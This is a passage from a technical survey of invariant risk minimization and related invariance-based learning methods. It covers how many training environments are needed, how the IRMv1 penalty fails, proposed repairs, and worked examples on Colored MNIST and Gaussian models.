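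Now let there be one invariant feature with mean 2 and variance 1. Its weight $a$ must satisfy $4a-a^2=r\|b\|^2=2.4$, and the larger solution is $a\approx3.265$. The feature

$$u=3.265\,z_c+(1.2,\,2.4)\cdot z_s$$

has an optimal weight of exactly 1 in all three environments. It passes the environment test and is more accurate than the invariant feature in each of them. With equally common labels, the accuracies are as follows, where "reversed" again means that the spurious means change sign.

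| Predictor | Environments 1 and 3 | Environment 2 | 1 and 3, reversed | 2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant feature | 97.7% | 97.7% | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| Mixed feature $u$ | 98.3% | 99.4% | 83.6% | 54.2% |

The IRM objective therefore prefers a fake solution even though $E>d_s$ and the means are in general position.

If the mean of the invariant feature is 1 instead of 2, the equation becomes $2a-a^2=2.4$. The left side never exceeds 1, so no such feature exists and only invariant features pass the test. In this example, the fake solution appears only once the mean reaches $\sqrt{2.4}\approx1.55$. Oddly, a stronger invariant feature makes the fake solution possible. This may explain why IRM recovered so well just above the threshold in the experiment, where the invariant features had a signal-to-noise ratio of only about 0.58.

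The problem also disappears when the variances are equal. The only linear function that fits them is then a constant, so the slope $g$ is zero and spurious features cannot enter the solution. With $d_s+2$ environments and unequal variances, generally no linear function fits all the variances, so the safe number of environments in general is $d_s+2$, not $d_s+1$. The difference hardly matters when $d_s$ is large, but it means that $E>d_s$ alone does not guarantee that IRM's best solution is the invariant one.

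### Methods that need fewer environments

IRM uses only how the label depends on the features. If the distribution of the invariant features given the label is also the same in every environment, as it is in the Gaussian model, a learner can search directly for features with this property.

*Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (Wang, Balasubramaniam and colleagues, 2023) describes several ways to recover the invariant features. The simplest, ISR-Mean, compares the average input for one label across environments. The invariant features contribute the same amount to every average, so any difference between two averages points in a spurious direction. With $d_s+1$ means in general position, where $d_s$ is the number of spurious dimensions, the differences span all the spurious directions. The method removes those directions and trains an ordinary classifier on what remains. It needs one eigenvalue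 decomposition and avoids IRM's difficult optimization.

In the three-environment example, ISR-Mean would recover the invariant feature from the same data on which IRM prefers the mixed one.

Having more labels also reduces the number of environments needed if the spurious means for different labels are not mirror images of each other, because each label then provides its own set of differences. Wang and colleagues prove that with $K$ labels, about $d_s/K+1$ environments are enough. For 100 spurious features, that is 51 environments with two labels and 11 with ten. Their other method, ISR-Cov, is the two-environment comparison of covariances described earlier.

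*Iterative Feature Matching*, by Chen and colleagues, also compares covariances, but allows the spurious features to have almost any covariance matrix in each environment. The learner looks for a projection of the features whose covariance given the label is the same in every environment. Matching all the environments at once would require many of them, about $d/d_c$ by a rough count, because a projection from $d$ dimensions to $d_c$ has about $d_c\times d$ unknowns and each environment supplies about $d_c\times d_c$ equations.

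The algorithm instead divides the environments into small groups and uses a new group in each round. It finds the largest set of dimensions whose covariances match across the environments in that group and discards the rest. A spurious direction that happens to match in one group is unlikely to match in the next. Each round removes at least about half of the remaining spurious dimensions, so the number of rounds grows with $\log d_s$. The number of environments needed also grows with $\log d_s$, up to further logarithmic factors.

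This result assumes that each environment's spurious covariance contains an independent random part, $GG^\top$, where the entries of $G$ are standard normal. The remaining part can be arbitrary, within a bound. The random part makes accidental matches unlikely in every direction. If the environments shared the same spurious covariance, matching could not distinguish invariant features from spurious ones.

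Chen and colleagues also show that IRM and ERM can still fail despite the extra randomness. The intersecting ellipsoids described earlier still yield a fake feature for IRM when $E\le d_s$. For ERM, they describe cases in which any linear classifier above a certain training accuracy is wrong at least half the time in every reversed environment. When the spurious features are much stronger than the invariant ones, that threshold is only slightly above 50%.

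In simulations with 3 invariant and 32 spurious features, iterative matching had the highest test accuracy as the number of environments varied from 3 to 15. Chen and colleagues then tried a related idea on handwritten digits with an added row of noise pixels. The noise was related to the digit in training but not in the test, and its covariance varied across 12 training environments. In a three-layer network with narrowing layers, ERM reached 56.0% accuracy and IRM 56.1%. CORAL, which matches the feature distributions at the last layer, reached 65.2%. Matching them at all three layers gave 77.9%, or 75.5% when each layer used a separate group of environments. All these figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the training settings by test accuracy.

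Methods that require matching distributions may discard a useful feature that IRM's test would accept. For example, if the cows in one country belong mostly to one breed, such a method may discard shape because the distribution of shapes among cows differs between countries, even if shape identifies a cow equally well everywhere. Chen and colleagues also mention a simpler algorithm for their model that needs only a constant number of environments, but they call it "extremely brittle" because it depends so closely on the assumed data.

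A few environments can also be enough in causal discovery, where the aim is to find which variables cause which. Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *Causal learning with the invariance principle*, prove that one base environment and two others are enough to identify the causal graph, even when the causal relations are non-linear. However, their proof assumes that the learner observes the causal variables themselves and that there are no hidden common causes. It also assumes that the noise behind every variable shifts between environments, while the mechanisms stay fixed and invertible. An invariant-feature learner usually has to build its features from pixels or words, and this freedom allows it to build a fake invariant feature.

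### When invariance extends to unseen environments

IRM needed only two environments in the two-bit version of Colored MNIST, but it may need more than a hundred in the Gaussian model. Results from Kamath and colleagues help explain the difference.

They describe each environment by a parameter $\theta$, such as the rate at which colour disagrees with the label, and ask when a predictor that is invariant for the training values of $\theta$ is invariant for all values. The family of environments must be restricted, since an unrelated environment could always break the invariance. Requiring the data distribution to change continuously with $\theta$ is not enough. In their Proposition 7, which meets this requirement, $\theta$ ranges from 0 to 1 and training covers every value between 0 and $\tfrac14$. Even with these infinitely many training environments, the invariant predictors for the training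 range differ from those for the whole family, because the distribution can start to change in a new way just outside that range.

Proposition 8 rules this out by assuming that the probabilities are analytic functions of $\theta$. An analytic function equals its power series near each point, so its values on a small interval determine its values on the whole connected range. Under this assumption, if there are finitely many possible inputs and labels, almost any choice of two or more training environments gives the same invariant predictors as the full family.

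The proof uses the fact that, for a given representation, the mean label at each feature value is an analytic function of $\theta$. If that mean is not constant over the family, two randomly chosen environments agree on it with probability zero. A finite set of inputs has only finitely many essentially different representations, so the probability that any representation with a non-constant mean passes the test is also zero.

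With continuous inputs, the learner can choose among infinitely many representations after seeing the environments. In the Gaussian model, any direction fixed in advance would almost certainly fail the test, but the direction $p$ passes because it is calculated from the training means and variances. For infinite input spaces, the corresponding result of Kamath and colleagues requires the training environments to fill a region of positive volume in the parameter space, which no finite collection can do. The weaker test, which checks only whether rescaling the predictions would help, has the same requirement even with finite inputs. Adding environments does not fix every failure of that test.

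The words "almost any" leave room for the exceptions that Proposition 8 excludes, such as the stamp in the corner of the image, which is equally reliable in both training environments. This exact agreement would have probability zero if someone drew the stamp's reliability at random for each environment, but researchers rarely collect data that way. Two hospitals might use the same scanner, or two countries the same brand of camera, so exact agreement would not be surprising.

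### How different the environments must be

With unlimited data, a tiny difference between environments is as useful as a large one. In the two-bit problem, for example, colour error rates of 10% and 10.1% would be enough to exclude colour. With a limited sample, though, this difference would be indistinguishable from noise.

*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* works out the effect of sample size in the earlier model with a numerical label, where $z_s$ equals $\mu_e y$ plus noise. The label is a weighted sum of the invariant features plus noise. The learner has to find the $d_c$-dimensional space of invariant features. It counts a set of features as invariant only if the whole distribution of the label given those features is the same in every environment.

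The paper measures diversity with a number $\gamma$. For each spurious feature, take its expected value given the invariant features, and find the largest difference in this value between any two environments. Then

$$\gamma^2=\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_j\Big(\max_e \mathbb{E}_e[z_{s,j}\mid z_c]-\min_e \mathbb{E}_e[z_{s,j}\mid z_c]\Big)^2\Big],$$

where $j$ runs over the spurious features and the outer average is over $z_c$. In the paper's main model, the weights on the invariant features have length 1 and those features are standard normal. There $\gamma$ is simply the largest difference between two environments in any one component of $\mu_e$.

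A large $\gamma$ is not sufficient, because it may come from a change in one direction while other directions stay the same. The means $(2,0)$ and $(1,2)$ differ by 2 in their second component, so $\gamma=2$. But the combination $2z_{s,1}+z_{s,2}$ has the same relation to the label in both environments, since $(2,1)\cdot\mu_e=4$ in each. The paper therefore adds a condition on the matrix

$$\mathcal{F}=\sum_{e<e'}(\mu_e-\mu_{e'})(\mu_e-\mu_{e'})^\top.$$

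If $\mathcal{F}$ has full rank, the environments differ in every spurious direction, and the invariant space is identifiable except at exceptional parameter values. The smallest eigenvalue of $\mathcal{F}$ measures how much the environments differ in the direction where they differ least. For these two means, this eigenvalue is 0. Adding a third environment with mean $(0,1)$ leaves $\gamma$ at 2 but raises the smallest eigenvalue to 3.

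The rank of $\mathcal{F}$ is at most $E-1$, so this condition requires at least $d_s+1$ environments. That matches the count for the classification model with equal variances. According to the paper, fewer may be enough if the spurious variation has a simpler structure.

When the smallest eigenvalue of $\mathcal{F}$ is at least a constant times $\gamma^2$, the critical number of samples per environment is proportional to

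$$n^*\propto\frac{d_c\,d_s}{E\,\gamma^2}.$$

With fewer than half of $n^*$, every method has a substantial worst-case error. With more than twice $n^*$, some method has an expected squared error that falls in proportion to $d_cd_s/(nE\gamma^2)$, where $n$ is the number of samples per environment. Doubling the differences between environments therefore reduces this error as much as collecting four times the data. If the environments barely differ in some direction, the smallest eigenvalue replaces $\gamma^2$ and the requirement can be far higher. The result also assumes that the problem is statistically well behaved near the true solution. Its constants are unknown, so it describes how the sample size scales but doesn't give the number of samples to collect.

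The paper's simulations usually have 20 features, 4 of them invariant, and 4 environments. The score is the fraction of selected features that are invariant. Raising $\gamma$ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the score from 20%, about what random selection would give, to 100%. Increasing the sample from 200 to 2,000 raised it from 70% to 100%, and increasing the signal-to-noise ratio tenfold raised it from 75% to 93%. Four environments could suffice for 16 spurious features because the learner could only select features, not form weighted sums of them. The simulations therefore support the claim that diversity matters but do not test the $d_s+1$ count.

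The results on image data are harder to interpret. The paper compares low and high diversity on Colored MNIST, on CelebA, where hair colour is correlated with sex, and on Waterbirds, where bird type is correlated with background. The table gives worst-group accuracy and a diagnostic value, $\hat\gamma$.

| Data set | $\hat\gamma$, low to high | ERM, low to high | IRM, low to high |
|---|---|---|---|
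| Colored MNIST | 0.12 to 0.45 | 54% to 76% | 61% to 84% |
| CelebA | 0.18 to 0.38 | 76% to 89% | 82% to 90% |
| Waterbirds | 0.22 to 0.42 | 68% to 84% | 74% to 86% |

IRM does better with high diversity, but so does ERM, which doesn't use the environments. On CelebA and Waterbirds, ERM gains more than IRM does. For these two data sets, "high diversity" meant removing the spurious bias that the environments shared, which made the task easier. The paper acknowledges that this is only a stand-in for $\gamma$. On Colored MNIST, IRM beats ERM by seven points even at $\gamma=0$, where comparing environments should provide no information about colour, so some other effect of the training method must account for the difference.

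A separate Colored MNIST experiment varied the sample size at $\gamma=0.4$. With 500 images, IRM was 10 percentage points less accurate than a model trained on grey images, and with 2,000 images the gap was 2 points. ERM's gap also shrank, from 13 points to 3, so more data helped in general, not just with finding invariant features.

To compute the diagnostic $\hat\gamma$, one trains an ordinary model and takes the features from the layer before its output. For each feature, one finds the correlation with the label in every environment and subtracts the smallest correlation from the largest. The median of these differences is $\hat\gamma$. If $\hat\gamma$ is small, the paper recommends collecting data from more varied environments before collecting more samples from similar ones.

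This advice is sensible and easy to follow, but a large $\hat\gamma$ does not show that the environments are diverse enough. In the original example with two environments and an invariant feature of mean 1, the invariant feature's correlation with the label is 0.71 in both environments. The correlations of the two spurious features change by 0.32 and 0.82, so $\hat\gamma$ is 0.32. That is well above the low-diversity values in the table, yet the fake direction $p$ passes the environment test exactly. The diagnostic misses this failure because it checks features one at a time, and the failure comes from combining them.

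### The cost of finding the invariant features

Even when the environments identify the invariant features, finding them may take too much computation. The same 2026 paper proves this under an assumption about prediction problems in which a few of many input variables determine the label through one hidden weighted sum. The assumption is that, for some of these problems, an exhaustive search can find the sum from a moderate amount of data, but no polynomial-time algorithm can. The paper then adds one spurious variable whose relation to the label changes between environments. Two environments are enough to identify the new problem's single invariant direction, but any polynomial-time method that found it with reasonable accuracy would also solve the original problem, contradicting the assumption.

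Well-studied conjectures about finding hidden structure in random data motivate the assumption, but the paper does not claim that existing results based on those conjectures directly imply it. The difficulty in the theorem lies in finding a hidden predictive direction at all, which is not specific to spurious correlations. The added variable is easy to detect, and the problem would remain just as hard if someone identified and deleted it. In the paper's simulations, which do not implement this construction, exhaustive search needed up to 27 times fewer samples than the best polynomial-time method.

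In *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*, Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025) study linear regression on observed variables in two environments. They show that it is NP-hard to decide whether there is a non-empty set of variables whose best regression coefficients are non-zero and identical in both environments. This holds even when the learner knows the exact covariances, without sampling error. No polynomial-time algorithm can therefore answer the question in every case unless P = NP.

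Gu and colleagues prove this by translating 3SAT, a standard logic problem, into the regression question. The regression problem remains NP-hard even when the two environments uniquely identify the true invariant solution, so the difficulty doesn't come from having many solutions to choose from. Achieving a reasonable prediction error is also hard in the worst case, even if the exact set of variables isn't required. In sparse regression, by contrast, where the outcome depends on only a few variables, a simple penalty on the size of the coefficients usually gives good predictions quickly, even if it selects some wrong variables.

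These worst-case results do not contradict the fast methods based on means and covariances. Those methods assume that the invariant features have the same distribution given the label in every environment, which lets the learner find them directly. The regression problem allows almost any pattern of covariances, so a general method may have to try very many subsets.

As a compromise, Gu and colleagues fit one regression to the pooled data but penalize each variable according to how much the predictions could vary across environments when the model includes it. Calculating this penalty is feasible for small sets of variables, and under additional structural assumptions a strong enough penalty recovers the invariant solution. A weaker penalty keeps some of the spurious variables, which can be useful if the new environment resembles the old ones. In their example, the background matches the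 animal in 95% of the photographs from one environment and 70% from another. Dropping the background protects against a reversal of this association, but it gives up useful information in any new environment where the background still matches more than 50% of the time.

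## Can the practical penalty be zero when the representation is not invariant?

The practical penalty, IRMv1, can be exactly zero even when the relation between a predictor's output and the label changes from one training environment to the next. This is because IRMv1 checks only whether rescaling all the predictions would lower the loss. The fake features described so far are a different case, since they pass the full environment test.

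### What the scalar test leaves out

For squared loss, IRMv1's penalty on the prediction $\Phi$ is zero when

$$\mathbb{E}_e[\Phi(\Phi-Y)]=0$$

in every training environment $e$. The full test requires $\mathbb{E}_e[Y\mid\Phi=h]=h$ for every value $h$ of the prediction, so the predictions must be right on average at each value separately. The scalar test multiplies each error by the prediction and requires only that the products average to zero. Predictions that are too high at one value can therefore offset predictions that are too low at another.

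*The Missing Invariance Principle Found* reaches the same conclusion for other standard losses. The full test allows any small change to the classifier's output, while the scalar test allows only a change proportional to the output, which leaves one equation per environment. Every predictor that passes the full test therefore passes the scalar test, but some predictors pass only the scalar test. Replacing the scalar with a linear classifier on many features would not help, because Kamath and colleagues prove that, for squared and logistic loss, both accept exactly the same predictors.

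Arjovsky and colleagues used the gradient because it is easy to compute and avoids two problems with the penalty they first considered, the distance between the shared classifier and the best classifier for each environment. Suppose the representation multiplies a spurious feature by a number $c$. As $c$ approaches zero, the best classifier compensates by putting an ever larger weight on that feature, so the distance jumps at $c=0$, where the invariant solution lies. The distance also approaches zero as $c$ grows.

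### A predictor that passes

Kamath and colleagues found a counterexample by changing the numbers in the two-bit problem where IRM succeeds. The invariant feature, the digit bit $X_1$, now disagrees with the label 10% of the time. The colour bit $X_2$ is less reliable, disagreeing 20% of the time in one training environment and 25% in the other.

Consider predictors of the form $w_1X_1+w_2X_2$. Let $a=0.8$ be the correlation of the digit with the label, and let $b$ be the correlation of colour with the label, which is 0.6 in the first environment and 0.5 in the second. The scalar test becomes

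$$w_1^2+w_2^2+2abw_1w_2=aw_1+bw_2.$$

Subtracting one environment's equation from the other's leaves $2aw_1w_2=w_2$. One possibility is $w_2=0$, which gives either the constant zero or the correct invariant predictor, $0.8X_1$. The other is $w_1=1/(2a)=0.625$, and substituting this back gives

$$w_2=\pm\sqrt{\tfrac12-\tfrac{1}{4a^2}}\approx\pm0.331.$$

With the positive sign, the prediction is 0.9557 when both bits are 1 and 0.2943 when the digit bit is 1 and the colour bit is $-1$. Reversing both bits reverses the sign of the prediction. The table compares these predictions with the true mean of the label.

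| Digit bit, colour bit | Prediction | True mean, colour wrong 20% | True mean, colour wrong 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0.956 | 0.946 | 0.929 |
| 1, −1 | 0.294 | 0.385 | 0.500 |

The prediction is slightly too high when the bits agree and much too low when they disagree. In the first environment, the bits agree 74% of the time. Those cases contribute $0.74\times0.956\times0.0098=0.0069$ to the scalar test, and the others contribute $0.26\times0.294\times(-0.0903)=-0.0069$. In the second environment, the contributions are $0.018$ and $-0.018$. The penalty is therefore exactly zero in both environments, although the mean label for the second row changes from 0.385 to 0.5.

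This predictor also has a lower training loss than the invariant one, so a learner that enforces the scalar test exactly will select it. The table gives the squared loss, again defined as half the squared error.

| Predictor | Colour wrong 20% | Colour wrong 25% | Colour wrong 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.150 | 0.161 | 0.304 |
| IRM with the full test | 0.180 | 0.180 | 0.180 |
| IRM with the scalar test | 0.151 | 0.167 | 0.382 |

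Kamath and colleagues print 0.28 for ERM in the last column, but that is the loss at a colour error of 80%, not 90%. With either figure, the scalar version of IRM does worse than ERM in the reversed environment. It relies more on colour, with a weight of 0.331 compared with 0.246. Increasing the penalty weight $\lambda$ moves the IRMv1 solution smoothly from the ERM predictor to the scalar IRM predictor, so a stronger penalty increases its reliance on colour.

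All three predictors take their sign from the digit and are right 90% of the time in every environment. The scalar-test predictor fails because its confidence still depends on colour, which distorts its probabilities but not its decisions.

The extra solutions exist only if $a^2>\tfrac12$, meaning the digit is wrong less than 14.6% or more than 85.4% of the time. Léon Bottou, one of the creators of IRM, supplied this closed-form analysis. The gap did not appear in the original problem because its digit error was 25%. For logistic loss, the limit is about 7.7%. With a digit error of 5% and colour errors of 10% and 20%, the scalar test accepts a predictor with log-odds of 4.98 when the bits agree and 0.90 when they disagree. The correct log-odds are 2.94 in both cases.

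### Why more environments do not help

The scalar-test predictor passes in every environment where the digit is wrong 10% of the time, whatever the colour error. Substituting $w_1=0.625$ and $w_2=0.331$ into the equation above turns both sides into $0.5+0.331b$, so the equation holds for every $b$. Adding more of these environments therefore doesn't exclude the predictor, whereas adding environments in the Gaussian model eventually excluded the fake direction.

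Kamath and colleagues prove a more general version. For any predictor, the gradient in one of these environments has the form $F+\beta_eG$, where $\beta_e$ is the colour error and $F$ and $G$ do not depend on it. If the gradient is zero at two different colour errors, $F$ and $G$ must both be zero, so the gradient is zero at every colour error. Adding more environments of this kind therefore does not make the scalar test stricter. The penalty is zero even in the environment where colour is wrong 90% of the time, so measuring it on held-out environments of this kind would not expose the failure.

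Extra environments can still change which passing predictor has the lowest loss. The loss of the scalar-test predictor rises linearly with the colour error and reaches that of the invariant predictor at about 29%. If the average colour error in training is below that, the scalar-test predictor has the lowest loss, however many environments there are. Between about 29% and 71%, the invariant predictor has the lowest loss, and above about 71%, the solution with a negative colour weight does. *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (2022) similarly says that the relaxed constraint admits additional predictors and that the learner picks one of them whenever its training loss is lower.

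Two environments are enough for the full test to exclude the scalar-test predictor in this problem. But even the full test does not guarantee the best worst-case performance. Kamath and colleagues construct another problem with two features that each take the values $-1$, 0 and 1. In every environment, the mean label given either feature alone is 0.3 times that feature. Both features are genuinely invariant, but no invariant predictor can use both. The second feature is non-zero more often in some environments than in others, so the loss of a predictor that uses it varies. If the second feature is non-zero unusually often in all the training environments, IRM selects it, and the resulting predictor is no better than predicting zero in the worst environment.

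### Images and finite samples

Kamath and colleagues then trained neural networks on the coloured digits, using the 2019 architecture with squared loss. In the 2019 experiments, IRMv1's settings were chosen partly by performance in the test environment, which gave it an advantage over ERM. Kamath and colleagues instead ran each method 100 times with random settings and training splits, and looked at the whole range of results.

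On the original problem, IRMv1 had a clearly lower test loss than ERM, but the run with the best IRMv1 training objective was notably worse in the test environment than a constant prediction of zero. With a digit error of 10% and colour errors of 20% and 25%, the two methods had about the same test loss. For both methods, the run with the best training objective was about as good as the constant zero.

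IRMv1 was not worse than ERM here, although the calculation for the two bits predicts that it should be. But a network has to extract the digit from an image, and training may not reach the best value of the objective. IRMv1's failure was clearer when the researchers used a network that processed the grey image and the colour separately, and clearest when they swapped the roles, making colour the invariant feature. The effect was generally weaker with logistic loss. The experiments support the main point, that IRMv1 can lose its advantage on a small variation of its own test problem, more firmly than they support the predicted ranking of the two methods.

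Finite samples cause the opposite problem. The invariant predictor passes the exact tests only if its relation to the label is identical in every environment, and random variation in the data breaks this equality. Kamath and colleagues give an example with three environments where the digit is wrong 25% of the time and colour is wrong 10%, 20% and 30% of the time. The scalar test finds the invariant predictor. To imitate sampling noise, they then change the digit errors to 24.5%, 25.5% and 25.1% and make similarly small changes to the colour errors. The correct weight on the digit now differs slightly between environments, so no useful predictor satisfies all three equations, and the learner outputs zero for every input.

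IRMv1 tolerates such noise because its penalty is soft, but only if $\lambda$ is not too large. As $\lambda$ increases, its solution on the noisy environments first follows the noise-free solution, then drops abruptly to zero. A weak penalty leaves the learner close to ERM, and a very strong one removes the invariant feature along with the spurious one. Increasing $\lambda$ gradually as the sample grows could avoid both outcomes in principle. Kamath and colleagues also suggest accepting any classifier whose loss is within a small margin of the best, but they leave open how to implement this for unrestricted classifiers.

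### Similar environments and small penalties

A small nonzero penalty can also be ineffective. In the two-bit problem where IRM succeeds, the ERM predictor's gradient has a magnitude of only about 0.042 in each training environment, so the penalty, which is its square, is 0.0018. The invariant predictor has no penalty, but its total training loss is 0.31 higher, so its IRMv1 objective is lower than the ERM predictor's only when $\lambda$ exceeds about 87.

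If the colour errors are 14% and 16% instead of 10% and 20%, the pooled data and the ERM predictor stay the same. But the gradients are five times smaller and the penalty is 25 times smaller, so the necessary $\lambda$ rises to about 2,200. Environments that differ little therefore require a very large $\lambda$, and sampling noise also does the most harm in this case.

Yoshida and Slavakis give a general bound on the penalty. Suppose the loss is never negative, its total over the training environments is at most $\delta$, and its gradient with respect to the scalar $w$ changes at a rate of at most $L$. Then, in every training environment,

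$$|\nabla_wR^e(w\cdot\Phi)|^2\le2L\delta.$$

The proof uses one step of gradient descent on $w$. A step of size $1/L$ lowers the loss by at least $|\nabla_wR^e|^2/(2L)$. The loss starts no higher than $\delta$ and cannot fall below zero, so $|\nabla_wR^e|^2 \le 2L\delta$.

The bound applies to every predictor with a low training loss, whatever features it uses. When the training environments are similar, one spurious rule can fit all of them well, which makes the penalty small during training, though it may be large in a new environment. The bound is most relevant to large networks, which can make the training loss very small, and is less informative when labels are noisy. For the ERM predictor above, the bound is about 0.5 and the actual penalty is 0.0018, so the penalty is small because the environments are similar, not because the loss is low.

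The proposed repair adapts the idea behind V-REx, which is to imagine environments more extreme than those in the data. Yoshida and Slavakis first replace the square of the average gradient with the average of the squared gradients:

$$J_e(\Phi)=\mathbb{E}_e\big[|\nabla_{w|w=1}\,\ell(w\cdot\Phi(X),Y)|^2\big],$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on one example. $J_e$ is never smaller than the original penalty. It is also linear in the data distribution, so a weighted sum of the $J_e$ is the penalty for a mixture of environments, and negative weights extrapolate beyond them.

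One version, mm-IRMv1, uses the largest weighted sum whose weights add up to 1 and are all at least $\alpha_{\min}$, which may be negative. With $E$ environments, this equals

$$(1-\alpha_{\min}E)\max_eJ_e(\Phi)+\alpha_{\min}\sum_eJ_e(\Phi).$$

The other version, v-IRMv1, adds $\gamma$ times the variance of the $J_e$ to their sum.

A drawback of this change is that $J_e$ is not zero for the correct predictor when labels are noisy. In the two-bit problem where IRM succeeds, $J_e$ is 0.188 in both environments for the invariant predictor, but only 0.099 and 0.180 for the ERM predictor. The sum alone therefore favors ERM. With $\alpha_{\min}=-1$, mm-IRMv1 favors the invariant predictor, at 0.188 against 0.261 for ERM. v-IRMv1 does so only if $\gamma$ exceeds about 59.

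Yoshida and Slavakis tested both versions on a regression problem with five invariant and five spurious features. A number $e$ sets the spread of the invariant features and the noise in the spurious ones. The correct weights are 1 for each invariant feature and 0 for each spurious one. The table gives the mean squared error in the five invariant weights, averaged over three runs.

| Values of $e$ in training | IRMv1 | v-IRMv1 | mm-IRMv1 |
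|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 2 | 0.487 | 0.414 | 0.218 |
| 0.2 and 1 | 0.798 | 0.503 | 0.222 |
| 0.2 and 0.6 | 1.418 | 1.151 | 1.006 |
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 | 1.179 | 0.776 | 0.736 |

Both versions improve on IRMv1 in every row, although the results in the first row vary so much between runs that the differences there mean little. The last row shows that five similar environments are less useful than two very different ones. Setting all the invariant weights to zero would give an error of exactly 1, so in the third row even the best method does no better than ignoring the invariant features.

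On images, the researchers used ResNet-18, a network with about 12 million parameters. On Colored MNIST, test accuracy was 30.9% for ERM, 64.7% for IRMv1, 68.1% for v-IRMv1 and 66.8% for mm-IRMv1. During the last 50 passes through the data, IRMv1's penalty was close to zero. The penalties of v-IRMv1 and mm-IRMv1 had fallen less, yet both had higher test accuracy. *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) also reports an IRMv1 penalty close to zero without invariant predictions. A low penalty at the end of training is therefore weak evidence of invariance.

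The gains were smaller on four image data sets, where average accuracy was 68.2% for IRMv1, 69.3% for v-IRMv1 and 68.0% for mm-IRMv1. On PACS, which tests whether a classifier trained on photographs, cartoons and sketches works on paintings, ERM reached 76.7% and v-IRMv1 75.9%. Yoshida and Slavakis attribute the weaker results of mm-IRMv1 to the maximum in its penalty, because the environment with the largest $J_e$ can change abruptly during training. In a smaller network with about 0.3 million parameters, mm-IRMv1 did better than v-IRMv1.

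These results support the repair as a modest improvement, but they don't show why it works. The image experiments tested $\gamma$ only up to 1, well below the 59 in the calculation above, although the necessary value depends on the loss function. The Colored MNIST experiment also used data from the test environment to choose its settings, so its accuracy figures are optimistic.

### Removing a shortcut or only shrinking it

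A stronger penalty may reduce a model's use of a spurious feature without ever reducing it to zero. In *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, Wang, He and Cui (2026) calculate when this happens, using a method from Landau's theory of phase transitions, which physicists use to describe how a magnet loses its magnetization as it warms.

Their basic model has one feature $X$ and predicts $\beta X$, where $\beta=w\theta$. The representation multiplies the feature by $w$ and the classifier multiplies the result by $\theta$, as in a very small two-layer network. The size of $\beta$, called the loading, measures how much the model uses the feature. The objective, apart from a constant, is

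$$-a\beta+\tfrac12 m\beta^2+\tfrac12\mu\,(w^2+\theta^2)+\tfrac12\gamma\,(\lambda_2w^2+\lambda_4\beta^2).$$

Here $a$ is the average of $XY$, which measures how well the feature predicts the label, and $m$ is the average of $X^2$. The number $\gamma$ now measures how much the feature changes between environments. Weight decay, a standard penalty on large parameters, has strength $\mu$. The remaining terms are two possible invariance penalties, one on $w^2$ with strength $\lambda_2$ and one on $(w\theta)^2$ with strength $\lambda_4$.

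At a minimum where the model uses the feature, the derivatives with respect to $w$ and $\theta$ are zero. Multiplying the two resulting equations together and cancelling $w\theta$ gives

$$\big(a-(m+\lambda_4\gamma)\beta\big)^2=\mu(\mu+\lambda_2\gamma),$$

and therefore

$$|\beta|=\frac{\max\big(0,\ |a|-\sqrt{\mu(\mu+\lambda_2\gamma)}\big)}{m+\lambda_4\gamma}.$$

Increasing $\lambda_2$ lowers the numerator until it reaches zero. Increasing $\lambda_4$ only raises the denominator, so the loading shrinks but never disappears. Wang and colleagues use $a=0.5$, $m=2.25$, $\gamma=1$ and $\mu=0.2$ in one of their tests, which gives these loadings when only one of the penalties is active:

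| Strength of the penalty | Loading, penalty on $w^2$ | Loading, penalty on $(w\theta)^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.133 | 0.133 |
| 0.5 | 0.056 | 0.109 |
| 1.05 | 0 | 0.091 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.024 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.003 |

The difference arises because $w$ and $\theta$ are both small when the model barely uses the feature. The benefit of using it, $a\,w\theta$, and a penalty on $w^2$ are then both products of two small numbers, so a strong enough penalty outweighs the benefit. A penalty on $(w\theta)^2$ is a product of four small numbers, so it is smaller than the benefit when $w$ and $\theta$ are close enough to zero, however strong the penalty is.

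The critical strength of 1.05 also depends on weight decay. With $\mu=0.02$ it would be about 12.5. Without weight decay, no finite strength would remove the feature, because the model could reduce the penalty without changing the prediction by making $w$ smaller and $\theta$ larger.

IRMv1's penalty belongs to the type that only shrinks the loading. If $c_e$ and $q_e$ are the averages of $XY$ and $X^2$ in environment $e$, the penalty is the average over environments of

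$$(-c_e\beta+q_e\beta^2)^2.$$

For small $\beta$, the IRMv1 penalty is approximately $\beta^2$ times the average of $c_e^2$, where $\beta^2=(w\theta)^2$. This leading term depends on how strongly the feature predicts the label, not on how much that strength varies across environments, so near zero IRMv1 penalizes invariant and spurious features alike. The penalties differ only at larger loadings, where the penalty for an invariant feature with constant $c_e$ and $q_e$ returns to zero at the correct weight. The higher-order terms can also make the loading change unevenly as the penalty strength increases, and drop suddenly when that strength is high.

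V-REx is of the same type if a predictor that always outputs zero has the same loss in every environment. The leading term is then the variance of $c_e$ times $\beta^2$, which is zero for an invariant feature. The condition always holds for labels of $\pm1$ and a single feature, but it can fail in regression. When it fails, V-REx has an additional term proportional to $w\theta$, which can either suppress the feature or encourage its use. Penalties that compare the average representation across environments contain a $w^2$ term and can remove a feature completely if its average varies.

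Wang and colleagues checked the predicted critical strengths in 52 single-feature settings by estimating each strength from trained models, without using the theoretical value. They excluded 24 settings with too few usable measurements, and the estimates they show from the other 28 follow the predictions. In models with a stable feature, a shortcut and four noise features, IRMv1 and V-REx behaved broadly as expected. The same general patterns appeared in networks with one to three hidden layers.

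Another experiment used handwritten digits with a quarter of the labels flipped and a bright marker in one corner as the shortcut. The marker's correlation with the label ranged from about 0.66 to 0.74 in the four training environments and was $-0.70$ in the test environments. The score was the AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. A perfect digit classifier that ignored the marker would score about 0.75, while ERM scored 0.215.

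When every environment contained the same digit images, V-REx reduced the response to the marker to 0.6% of ERM's and scored 0.735. A penalty on differences in the average representation reduced the response to 1% and scored 0.734. So in practice, a penalty that only reduces reliance on the shortcut can work as well as one that can eliminate it. IRMv1 lost information about the digits earlier as its penalty increased.

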